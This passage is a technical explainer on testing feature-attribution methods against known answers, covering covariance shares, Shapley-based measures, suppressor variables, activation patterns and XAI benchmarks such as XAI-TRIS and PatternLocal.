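The choice of method can matter. Grömping applied the methods to fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, with five explanatory features. All of them ranked education first, except one whose results depend on the order of the features. Most ranked army examination results second, but the sizes of the shares varied greatly. PMVD and Pratt's measure gave education a large share and examination a much smaller one, while LMG gave education less and examination more.

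### Which division suits a test of attribution methods

The contrast between "equal split" and "averaging over orders" is misleading, because covariance shares are also an average over orders. If we switch on the terms one at a time, keeping the weights fixed, the first term raises the variance from 0 to 4 and the second then changes it by −2.2. In the opposite order, the second term adds 1 and the first then adds 0.8. The averages are $(4 + 0.8)/2 = 2.4$ and $(-2.2 + 1)/2 = -0.6$, which are the covariance shares.

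This holds for any number of features. Adding term $j$ to a set of terms $S$ changes the variance by

$$\mathrm{Var}(t_j) + 2 \sum_{k \in S} \mathrm{Cov}(t_j, t_k).$$

Each other term comes before $t_j$ in half of all orders, so averaging over orders cancels the factor of 2 on the covariances, and adding $t_j$ changes the variance by $\mathrm{Cov}(t_j, f)$ on average. Covariance shares are therefore the Shapley values of the variance when the model stays fixed. LMG gives different values because it fits a new regression at every step.

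Because of the refitting, LMG can't serve as a model-based known answer. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and a second feature that it ignores has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Iooss and Prieur's formula for the same averages, which they call "Shapley effects", gives the ignored feature a share of $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$, about a third of the total variance of 1. An attribution method that correctly gave this feature a score of zero for every input would therefore fail a test against LMG.

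LMG can still give a sensible answer to a question about the world. Grömping gives the example of a feature that affects the target only through the other features. Its weight is zero once the others are in the regression, yet changing it would change the target. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) similarly argues that interpretation calls for a measure of marginal predictive relevance, and that correlation between features biases most existing measures. These arguments concern known answers based on data, but a test of whether a method recovers what a given predictor computes needs shares that depend on the predictor's fixed weights.

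PMVD gives an ignored feature nothing, but it also relies on refitted regressions. Covariance shares come directly from the terms, so an evaluator can compute them from a table of attribution scores without fitting anything. A group's covariance share also stays the same when two of its features are replaced with their sum and difference. As the previous section showed, this replacement changes the individual terms but not the group's total, and the share depends only on that total. Pratt made this invariance a requirement, and Grömping objects to it because the replacement also changes how the group's members vary with other features. That objection matters when a regression is used to rank causes, but here the predictor's output is the same function of the data before and after the replacement.

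### Shares for curved functions

The derivation does not need straight lines. For an additive function $f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, the share of feature $j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(g_j(x_j), f)$. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives a covariance-based sensitivity index:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_j, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_j, f - g_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

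The two fractions on the right are the feature's own part and its half of the joint parts. Engineers use such indices to find which uncertain inputs make a simulation's output vary. Chastaing and Le Gratiet (2018), in *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, adapt the approach from Li and colleagues (2010). They show that with independent inputs the joint part is zero and the index equals the Sobol index, the standard measure for that case. If the function has interactions, each gets its own share.

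With curved functions, the joint part depends on the correlation between the functions $g_j$, which may differ greatly from the correlation between the features. Let $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. Values of $x_1$ equally far above and below zero give the same $x_1^2$, so $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ have a covariance of zero. The shares are therefore 2 and 1, and the joint part is zero.

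Transforming the features to remove their correlation does not necessarily help. *A Comparative Study of Polynomial Chaos Expansion-Based Methods for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimated these indices for a simulated power grid with three wind farms and three solar farms, using approximate models fitted to 60 runs of the simulator. A model built on the correlated inputs gave more accurate indices than models built on inputs first transformed to be independent.

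Wang and colleagues also recommend smoothing out the input with the largest index, for example with energy storage, because they argue that this reduces the output's variance most. The formula for removing a term shows that this is always right for two additive features but can be wrong for three. Suppose three terms have own parts of 4, 1 and 2, the first and third have a covariance of −1, the second and third have a covariance of 1, and the first and second have none. The shares are then 3, 2 and 2. Removing the first term, which has the largest share, lowers the variance by 2, but removing the second lowers it by 3.

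Iooss and Prieur repeat the objections that covariance-based indices can be negative and that the method restricts the joint distribution of the inputs. The restriction matters most when an evaluator has to work out the component functions from an unknown model. In a test on a linear predictor, the evaluator already knows them from the weights.

### Dividing accuracy instead of variance

Covariance shares describe how predictions vary, even if the predictions are bad. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, divides a model's accuracy among its features instead. Let $y$ be the target, and measure accuracy by how much the model reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the mean for everyone. If the predictions have the right mean, the reduction is

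$$\mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Var}(y - f) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, f) - \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Both quantities on the right split among the terms, which gives each feature the contribution

$$C_j = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, t_j) - \mathrm{Cov}(f, t_j).$$

Hentschel derives this formula from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions and calls it the Euler decomposition of explained fit (EDEF). For a linear model, it also follows from the fact that covariances add.

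Ordinary least squares chooses the weights so that the errors $y - f$ have zero covariance with every feature in the training data. It follows that $\mathrm{Cov}(y, t_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(f, t_j)$, and therefore

$$C_j = \mathrm{Cov}(y, t_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(f, t_j).$$

Dividing by the variance of $y$ gives Pratt's measure, which is the feature's standardized weight times its correlation with the target. So for a least-squares model on its own training data, Hentschel's contribution, Pratt's measure and the covariance share differ only in scale.

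On new data, the covariance shares can differ from the contributions $C_j$. Suppose the model with weights of 2 and −1 meets data in which the target is $x_1$ plus unrelated noise. The covariance shares are still 2.4 and −0.6, because the model and the features have not changed. But $C_1 = 4 - 2.4 = 1.6$ and $C_2 = -1.6 + 0.6 = -1.0$. Their sum, 0.6, is how much more accurate the model is than predicting the mean. The second term's contribution is negative, yet removing the term would make the model worse, because the first term alone does no better than the mean ($2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$). Like a covariance share, $C_j$ is an average over the orders in which the terms can be switched on. The second term adds 0.6 to the accuracy if it comes after the first but lowers it by 2.6 if it comes first, which averages to −1.0.

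Hentschel measured the difference from Pratt's measure in 100,000 simulated datasets, with five correlated features, 500 rows for fitting and 500 for evaluation. He converted both measures to proportions and took the largest gap for any feature in each dataset. The median gap was 0.015 when the features explained 60% of the target's variance. When they explained only 2%, it was 0.591, large enough that the two sets of proportions were practically unrelated. On the training data the gap was zero, as the algebra requires.

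The nearest existing method is SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. SAGE replaces features with random draws from the data, measures the loss of accuracy, and averages over feature orders, as Shapley values do. For squared error and an additive model, its target is exactly $C_j$, by the earlier argument about half of all orders, so SAGE estimates by sampling what Hentschel's formula gives directly.

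To compare EDEF with SAGE, Hentschel fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to half of a dataset of 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, and evaluated it on the other half. The two methods' proportions had a correlation of 0.99. EDEF took 0.0027 seconds, while SAGE took 280 seconds on a subset of 250 houses. The agreement mostly confirms that the software works, since both methods are meant to measure the same quantity here. Hentschel also compared them on a logistic regression for income, using log loss to measure accuracy. The correlation was 0.96, and the proportions for several features differed noticeably. In this case the two methods no longer measure the same quantity, even though the log-odds are linear.

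SHAP agreed less well with EDEF on the house prices, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Hentschel attributes this to altered inputs that break the correlations in the data. Another likely reason is that users usually summarize SHAP over a dataset by averaging the absolute scores, which discards how the scores move together. For a linear model with independent replacement, the scores themselves are the exact terms. In our two-feature example, if the features are normally distributed, the average absolute terms are 1.60 and 0.80, or 67% and 33% of their total. The covariance shares of the same terms are 133% and −33% of the variance.

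Hentschel's contributions are a poor known answer for testing an attribution method, because they depend on the target. Integrated gradients and SHAP, when applied to a prediction, use only the model and its inputs. In the example with new data, such methods could return 1.6 and −1.0 only by coincidence.

### A test with the covariance matrix

Covariance shares do not have this problem, and we can use them to test an attribution method. We first run the method on every input in a dataset, so that each feature $j$ has a column of scores $\phi_j$. We then compare the covariance matrix of these columns with the covariance matrix of the true terms, whose entries are $w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)$ on the same data. We also compare each $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, f)$ with the feature's covariance share. The identities hold exactly in any sample, so a small dataset cannot explain a mismatch.

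The benchmarks by Carmichael and Scheirer and by Agarwal and colleagues instead compare scores with a known answer one prediction at a time. Hentschel comes closer in an appendix, which obtains the covariance shares by multiplying a linear model's SHAP or integrated-gradients scores by its predictions and averaging the products. But the appendix is meant to explain why different importance measures often agree, not to test software. The properties of the test below are therefore derivations, not experimental results.

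One advantage is that the choice of a fixed baseline makes no difference. If a method returns $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - r_j)$ and $r_j$ is the same for every input, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, \phi_k) = w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j - r_j, \, x_k - r_k) = w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k),$$

because subtracting a constant does not change a covariance. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP with independent replacement all pass, and the evaluator need not convert between their baselines. The gradient fails clearly. Its scores are the same for every input, so its covariance matrix is all zeros.

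A baseline that varies with the input, such as a blurred copy of an image, does change the matrix. The equivalent for two features is to replace both with their average, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The terms are then $x_1 - x_2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and their total has a variance of 0.9 instead of 1.8. These scores are correct for the comparison the user asked for, but the total leaves out the variation in the prediction at the baseline.

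The sum of the shares is a much weaker check than the matrix. For any method that satisfies completeness with a fixed baseline,

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, f) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_j \phi_j, \, f\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f - f(r), \, f\big) = \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Only the sum of the scores on the left enters the calculation, whether or not the function is linear, so the scores may be assigned to the wrong features. The table shows the test's results for several sets of scores in the two-feature example.

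| Scores | Variance of $\phi_1$ | Covariance | Variance of $\phi_2$ | Shares | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True terms | 4 | −1.6 | 1 | 2.4, −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Terms swapped between features | 1 | −1.6 | 4 | −0.6, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Everything to feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0, 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All signs reversed | 4 | −1.6 | 1 | −2.4, 0.6 | −1.8 |
| $\frac{10x_1 - 8x_2}{3}, \; \frac{5x_2 - 4x_1}{3}$ | 4 | −1.6 | 1 | 2.4, −0.6 | 1.8 |

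Swapping the terms or giving everything to one feature leaves the sum at 1.8 but changes the matrix. Reversing every sign changes the shares but not the matrix. The scores in the last row pass every comparison in the table and satisfy completeness, yet they are wrong. At the point $(3, 3)$ they are 2 and 1, while the true terms are 6 and −3. These scores keep the part of each term that moves with the prediction and reverse the sign of the rest. The reversed parts cancel between the two features, so the sum of the scores stays the same.

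An evaluator who knows the weights also knows every term, so the simplest remedy is to compute the variance of $\phi_j - t_j$ for each feature. This variance is zero only if the score differs from the term by a constant across the dataset. The choice of baseline therefore still doesn't affect the result, but the wrong scores in the last row now fail, with a variance of 3.2. The matrix can still show which features a faulty method has confused. To check the baseline as well, the evaluator can compare each feature's average score with $w_j(\bar{x}_j - r_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean.

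## Correlated features and suppressor variables

A feature can change almost every prediction and still have a covariance share of zero. Consider a disease that raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a raw reading mixes the two effects. Let $s$ be the part of a patient's reading that comes from the disease and $d$ the part that comes from age, both measured from the average patient and independent of each other. A model receives the reading, $x_1 = s + d$, and the age effect, $x_2 = d$, and has to predict $s$. The best weights are $(1, -1)$:

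$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s.$$

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to introduce suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the target that improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Here the suppressor is age. If $s$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ a variance of 4, the best linear model that uses only the reading explains 20% of the variance in $s$. Age alone explains none of it, and the two together explain all.

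A patient with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$ has the features $(4, 3)$. The terms, measured from the average patient, are 4 and −3, and the prediction is 1. The age term is zero only for a patient whose age effect is exactly average. Its covariance share is nevertheless

$$\mathrm{Cov}(-d, \, s) = 0.$$

The terms' own parts are 5 and 4 and their joint part is −8, so giving each term half of the joint part leaves shares of 1 and 0. Although the age term's share is 0, removing it would make the prediction worse than predicting the average for everyone. The prediction would become $s + d$, with a mean squared error of 4, compared with 1 for the average.

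An evaluator therefore has two known answers for the same feature. The model-based answer for this patient's age is −3, because the model's age term adds that amount to its prediction. The data-based answer is zero, because age is unrelated to the disease. Researchers disagree about which answer an attribution method should return, and the choice largely determines which methods do well in a benchmark.

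### Activation patterns

In 2014, Haufe and several coauthors proposed interpreting a linear model through its activation pattern instead of its weights. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe it as the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f) = \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) \, w_k.$$

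The weights show how to combine the features to get the output. The pattern, divided by the variance of the output, gives the average change in each feature when the output is one unit higher. In the blood pressure example, the weights are $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, so patients with higher predictions have higher readings on average but are no older.

Multiplying the pattern by the weight gives the covariance share:

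$$w_j a_j = w_j \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(w_j x_j, f).$$

In the previous section's example, with weights of 2 and −1 and a correlation of 0.8, the pattern is $(1.2, 0.6)$ and the shares are 2.4 and −0.6. The second feature has a negative weight but a positive pattern value, because it tends to be high when the first feature is high.

Patterns and shares both assign zero to a perfectly cancelled suppressor, but they treat an ignored feature differently. The previous section's model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores a second feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Its pattern is $(1, 0.8)$, while its shares are 1 and 0. A feature gets a nonzero share only if the model gives it a nonzero weight and it is correlated with the output.

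The suppressor's value of zero also depends on how well the model has learned to cancel the noise. Suppose a penalty on large weights leaves the model with $(1, -0.5)$. Its output is then $s + 0.5d$, the pattern for age is 2, and its share is −1. Age is still unrelated to the disease, but it is now related to the model's predictions. This mismatch can't arise for a least-squares model on its own training data, because each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target.

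### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In 2018, Kindermans and coauthors extended the idea to neural networks with two methods that estimate a pattern for every unit from the data. One of them, PatternNet, backpropagates as the gradient does but uses these patterns in place of the weights, so on a linear model it returns the activation pattern.

PatternAttribution is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The z rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to $w_j x_j$. PatternAttribution replaces $x_j$ with the part of the feature that moves with the output, which is $a_j f(x) / \mathrm{Var}(f)$ if we measure every feature from its mean. On a linear model, starting from a relevance of $f(x)$, the scores are

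$$\phi_j = \frac{w_j a_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \, f(x).$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues give the linear result as $w_j a_j$, without the scaling. So on a linear model, PatternAttribution reduces to the covariance share multiplied by a factor that makes the scores sum to each prediction. Our patient with features $(4, 3)$ gets scores of 1 and 0, while the terms are 4 and −3.

These scores pass part of the covariance test from the previous section, because the covariance of each score with the prediction is $w_j a_j$, the correct share. But their covariance matrix is wrong, because every column of scores is a multiple of the same predictions. In the blood pressure example, the scores have variances of 1 and 0, while the terms have variances of 5 and 4.

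Any two patients with the same prediction therefore get the same scores. A patient with $s = 1$ and $d = -3$ has features $(-2, -3)$ and terms of −2 and 3, but PatternAttribution again returns 1 and 0. This violates linearity, one of the three requirements that leave the terms as the only possible scores. PatternAttribution would return $(x_1, 0)$ for the function $x_1$ alone and $(0, -x_2)$ for $-x_2$ alone. These add up to the terms, not to its scores for the whole model.

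### Formulas for a suppressor's score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what other methods return for a suppressor in a two-feature classification problem. The target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The informative feature is $x_1 = y + \eta_1$ and the suppressor is $x_2 = \eta_2$, where the two noise variables have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $c$. Scaled to a length of 1, the weights of the best classifier are

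$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2 \sigma_1^2 / \sigma_2^2}}.$$

Two methods in the table measure how much the mean squared error rises when a feature becomes unavailable. Pixel flipping, in its simplest form for a linear model, sets the feature's weight to zero. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values across the dataset. The last column gives the values of the formulas for $c = -0.8$, $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0.15$.

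| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\alpha$ | $-\alpha c \sigma_1 / \sigma_2$ | 0.44, 0.90 |
| Activation pattern | $\alpha (1 + \sigma_1^2 (1 - c^2))$ | 0 | 0.59, 0 |
| Pixel flipping | $2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 \sigma_1^2 (2c^2 - 1)$ | $\alpha^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$ | 0.73, 0.12 |
| Permutation importance | $2\alpha + 2\alpha^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$ | $2\alpha^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$ | 1.11, 0.24 |

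(The published formula for the activation pattern leaves out the 1, which comes from the variance of $y$. The suppressor's zero is correct either way.)

Every method in the table except the activation pattern gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated, but the size of that score varies widely. The suppressor's gradient is twice as large in magnitude as the informative feature's, so a user who kept only the feature with the largest gradient would discard the informative one. Pixel flipping and permutation importance rank the informative feature first. The suppressor's permutation score is exactly double its pixel-flipping score because shuffling both stops the cancellation and adds unrelated noise of the same size.

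Pixel flipping, a version of the deletion test described in the first section, is also a common way to test attribution methods. Removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives the suppressor a score of zero will look unfaithful. The deletion test therefore favors the model-based answer and cannot show which answer is right.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues find that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also give the suppressor nonzero scores. Their formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a function with a constant slope, but the correct score, $w_j(x_j - r_j)$, is also nonzero for almost every input. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is another method that gives the suppressor a score of zero. It takes the average prediction at each value of a feature and measures how much these averages vary. In our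 example, the average prediction is the same at every age.

### Shapley values with independent or conditional replacement

On a linear model, SHAP returns the terms if it fills in absent features independently of the present ones. With conditional replacement, it draws the absent features from cases that match the present ones, so $v(S)$ is the average prediction among those cases. This version takes the correlations into account, but it can still give a suppressor a nonzero attribution.

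It doesn't. If $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed, the average predictions in the blood pressure example are

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = \frac{x_1}{5}, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0, \quad v(\{1, 2\}) = x_1 - x_2.$$

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.4x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

Age gets no credit when it comes first, but when it comes after the reading, it gets credit for the whole improvement from a rough estimate to the exact answer. The table compares the resulting scores for our two patients, who both have a prediction of 1.

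| Scores | Patient (4, 3) | Patient (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms (independent replacement) | 4, −3 | −2, 3 |
| PatternAttribution | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |

For the second patient, the suppressor gets more than twice the score of the only informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their classification problem, where the suppressor's conditional Shapley value depends on the informative feature's value as well as its own.

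Conditional replacement also gives scores to features that the model does not use. In the model $f(x) = x_1$ from above, the unused feature's score is $0.4x_2$. The covariance of that score with the prediction is 0.32, which equals this feature's Shapley effect from the previous section. This match holds in general because the covariance between $v(S)$ and the prediction equals the variance of $v(S)$, and Shapley effects divide up that variance.

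Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that conditional averages are flawed for SHAP and that it should use independent replacement instead. Chen and colleagues posed the choice in the title of another 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In these small examples, conditional Shapley values match neither known answer, because they assign credit to a feature that the model ignores and to another that is unrelated to the target. They measure how much each value changes our best guess of the prediction as we learn the features one by one. An evaluator who uses the terms as the known answer should therefore expect the conditional version to fail whenever features are correlated, even if the software works correctly.

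### A benchmark with linear classifiers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested a range of methods against the data-based answer. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels, at each of five signal levels. Every image was a mixture of three components:

- a signal pattern with blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign gave the class
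- a distractor pattern with blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength was random and unrelated to the class
- random noise correlated across all the pixels

The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner. The signal made up 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8% of the mixture. The researchers trained logistic regressions, in two software versions, on 800 images from each dataset and used the other 200 for evaluation. Accuracy rose from chance at 0% signal to nearly perfect at 8%.

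The known answer was the set of pixels in the signal pattern. The main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other metric is the fraction of pixels above a threshold that belong to the signal, with the threshold set so that 90% of the non-signal pixels fall below it. This metric largely ignores missed signal pixels, because a classifier may not need all of them.

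At the highest signal level, the activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly. The correlation between each pixel and the output came next. SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and a generalization of it, deep Taylor decomposition, did moderately well. LIME and two forms of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. Anchors, which looks for a few feature values that are enough to keep a prediction stable, also did poorly.

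In the average maps, every method except the leading group and plain correlation gave substantial scores to the upper right corner, as did the classifiers' weights. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation scored it well above the lower left corner, which held signal without any distractor. In a harder version of the experiment, the signal was only in the upper left corner, so the classifier had to rely more on the suppressor pixels, and the methods rejected them less reliably.

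Wilming, Budding and colleagues ran SHAP with the option that accounts for correlations, so its result is evidence that conditional replacement fails to remove suppressors in practice too. They also noticed that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image closely matched the average maps and hardly resembled the image, which the formulas above show must happen on a linear model.

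The benchmark's definition of the known answer helps explain the ranking. The known answer is the set of pixels that covary with the class, and the activation pattern estimates that covariance. A method that returned every term of the classifier exactly would lose points for the upper right corner, where the classifier's weights are large. The benchmark shows that users can't rely on most attribution maps to locate the class information, but it doesn't show that the maps misdescribe the classifier.

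### Suppressors in deep networks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to problems that a linear classifier can't solve. The images contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T shape near the top left indicates one class and an L shape near the bottom right the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in fixed positions but multiply the background instead of adding to it.
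- **Rigid:** each shape appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on the combination of their signs.

Each task comes with three types of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs from the ImageNet collection. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar, so a background pixel next to a shape carries some of the same noise as the pixels inside it. A network can use that background pixel to reduce the noise inside the shape.

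For each combination, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and used 90% of them to train a fully connected network and a convolutional network, as well as a logistic regression for the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models were at least 80% accurate, and average accuracies ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They then compared 16 attribution methods with four alternatives that don't use the model: two edge-detection filters, random scores and the image itself. One metric measured how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the shape, and the other measured the fraction of the total score inside the shape.

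No method was best overall. The scores usually matched the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on independent noise, especially in the rigid task. On smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly every attribution method in the rigid and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, as the algebra would suggest, but poorly on most of the others, especially when the shapes moved. They were the best methods on XOR, where both shapes are always present in the same places, so a method that recovers the fixed shapes gets a perfect score. In the rigid task, the two kinds of network classified about equally well but produced very different maps.

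Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on smoothed noise to suppressors. That is plausible, but the deep networks' true terms are unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether the network uses the background pixels and the method reports this correctly, or the network ignores them and the method is wrong. The edge filter's success also suggests that a method can do well on the metrics by finding the shape, even if its scores are unrelated to the model. A later study from the same group, *Feature salience* (2026), points to a further cause. As Haufe and colleagues summarize it, attribution methods favored visually prominent features even when these were unrelated to the target or absent from the training data.

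If correlated inputs cause the trouble, a natural remedy is to remove the correlation before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this for the smoothed backgrounds. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. In the blood pressure example, the result depends on the kind of whitening. One version keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones and gives weights of 0.83 and −0.55, so the feature that corresponds to age still has a large score. Another version predicts the reading from age and keeps only the remainder. It gives weights of 1 and 0, but only because the new first feature is $x_1 - x_2$, which means the subtraction now happens during data preparation instead of in the model.

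PatternLocal takes the activation pattern to deep networks in a different way. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start with the weights $w$ of a linear approximation near the input, for example from LIME. They then take real data, give more weight to examples close to the input, and compute the covariance of each feature with the approximation's output:

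$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi(x_j, \, w^\top x)}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi(w^\top x) + \lambda}.$$

The subscript $\Pi$ marks the weighting by closeness, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that stabilizes the estimate.

They illustrate the method with an XOR problem that has a suppressor. The variables $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent, the features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses the sign of

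$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

The slopes of this product are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. The suppressor $x_3$ therefore has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, and LIME, SHAP and the gradient all give it a substantial score. For PatternLocal, the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear approximation is proportional to

$$w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2) = 0,$$

so the suppressor's score is zero, and the other two features keep scores proportional to $s_2$ and $s_1$.

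This proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds only if the weighting by closeness is so wide that it has little effect. A narrow weighting function selects a small round cloud of points in which the features are almost uncorrelated, which makes the pattern nearly equal to the weights. In the blood pressure model, with normally distributed features and a bell-shaped weighting function of width 10, about five times the features' standard deviations, age gets −0.04 times the reading's score. The factor is −0.5 at a width of 2 and −0.8 at a width of 1. Making PatternLocal's explanations more local therefore makes it worse at removing suppressors.

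Gjølbye and colleagues compared 11 methods, including PatternLocal, on the linear, rigid and XOR tasks from *XAI-TRIS*, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal clearly had the lowest errors on XOR. It also did best on the rigid task with independent noise, but with smoothed noise the edge filters did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, the filters failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps were closer to the lesions than LIME's. The researchers tuned every method's settings to match the known answer on separate images. This makes the comparison fair, but users of real networks have no known answer to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training data near each input, and images that line up with one another, as brain scans do but ordinary photographs don't.

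The data-based answer also has a gap when applied to the XOR problem. Wilming, Budding and colleagues define a feature as potentially important only if it is statistically related to the target by itself, and none of the three XOR features is. Knowing $x_1$ alone doesn't change the odds of either class, because $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. By that definition, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as unimportant as the suppressor. The researchers foresaw this difficulty with nonlinear data. *XAI-TRIS* instead takes its known answer from how the images were built, which requires a person to decide which ingredients count as signal.

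### Whether a suppressor should get a score

Haufe and colleagues call their requirement the statistical association property: if a method marks a feature as important, that feature must be statistically related to the target. This conflicts with the sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed along with integrated gradients. Under that axiom, if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Our patient, $(4, 3)$, and a baseline of $(4, 0)$ differ only in age, and their predictions are 1 and 4. Age must therefore get a nonzero score to satisfy the axiom, but because it is statistically unrelated to the target, it must get a score of zero to satisfy the association property. No method can satisfy both.

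The case for the association property rests on how people use explanations. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age may reject a good model because it gives weight to age. A researcher looking for causes of the disease may waste years studying age. Someone who wants to change the outcome may change a feature that affects the model's prediction but not the disease. In hiring, a large score for a protected attribute such as sex might mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes the effect of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, since its output can be independent of that feature. If our patient were older, the reading and the age effect would both rise, and the prediction would stay at 1.

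The opposing argument is about how the model responds to the numbers it receives. If a clerk records the patient's age effect as 0 instead of 3, the reading doesn't change and the prediction jumps from 1 to 4. If a method gives age a score of zero, its user gets no warning of this. Both observations are correct, but one concerns growing older, which affects both inputs, and the other concerns a recording error, which affects only one. Wilming, Budding and colleagues object that changing one input alone creates cases that do not follow the training data, and that such cases reveal little about the model in its intended use. That objection is reasonable for a model that receives only clean data from the same source, but weaker for a model in a hospital, where errors and changes in procedure are part of the intended use.

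Changes in the data show why a user may need both answers. Suppose a clinic starts to correct its readings for age, so that $x_1 = s$. If it also enters zero for the age effect, the model still predicts $s$ exactly. This is consistent with *Feature salience*, which notes that a model that has learned to suppress unwanted variation does not necessarily get worse on data without the suppressor. But if the clinic corrects the readings and still enters the age effect, the prediction becomes $s - d$, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The user can see this danger from the weight on age but not from the activation pattern. However, the weight alone can't show whether the model has learned a harmless correction or a false association between age and disease. *Feature salience* makes the same argument about watermarks in images, which a network may use as a shortcut or merely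 subtract.

The two sides disagree less than the term "false positives" suggests. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also related to the target. On a linear model, the covariance share is similar because it is zero if either the weight or the activation pattern is zero.

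However, the terms are still the right known answer for testing whether a method recovers what a predictor computes, and a score of −3 for our patient's age is correct. An evaluator who wants to know whether users will mistake that score for evidence about the disease should report the data-based comparison separately. If a benchmark merges the two comparisons into one accuracy figure, readers can't tell whether a method lost points for a programming error or for describing the model exactly.

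## Networks trained on additive data

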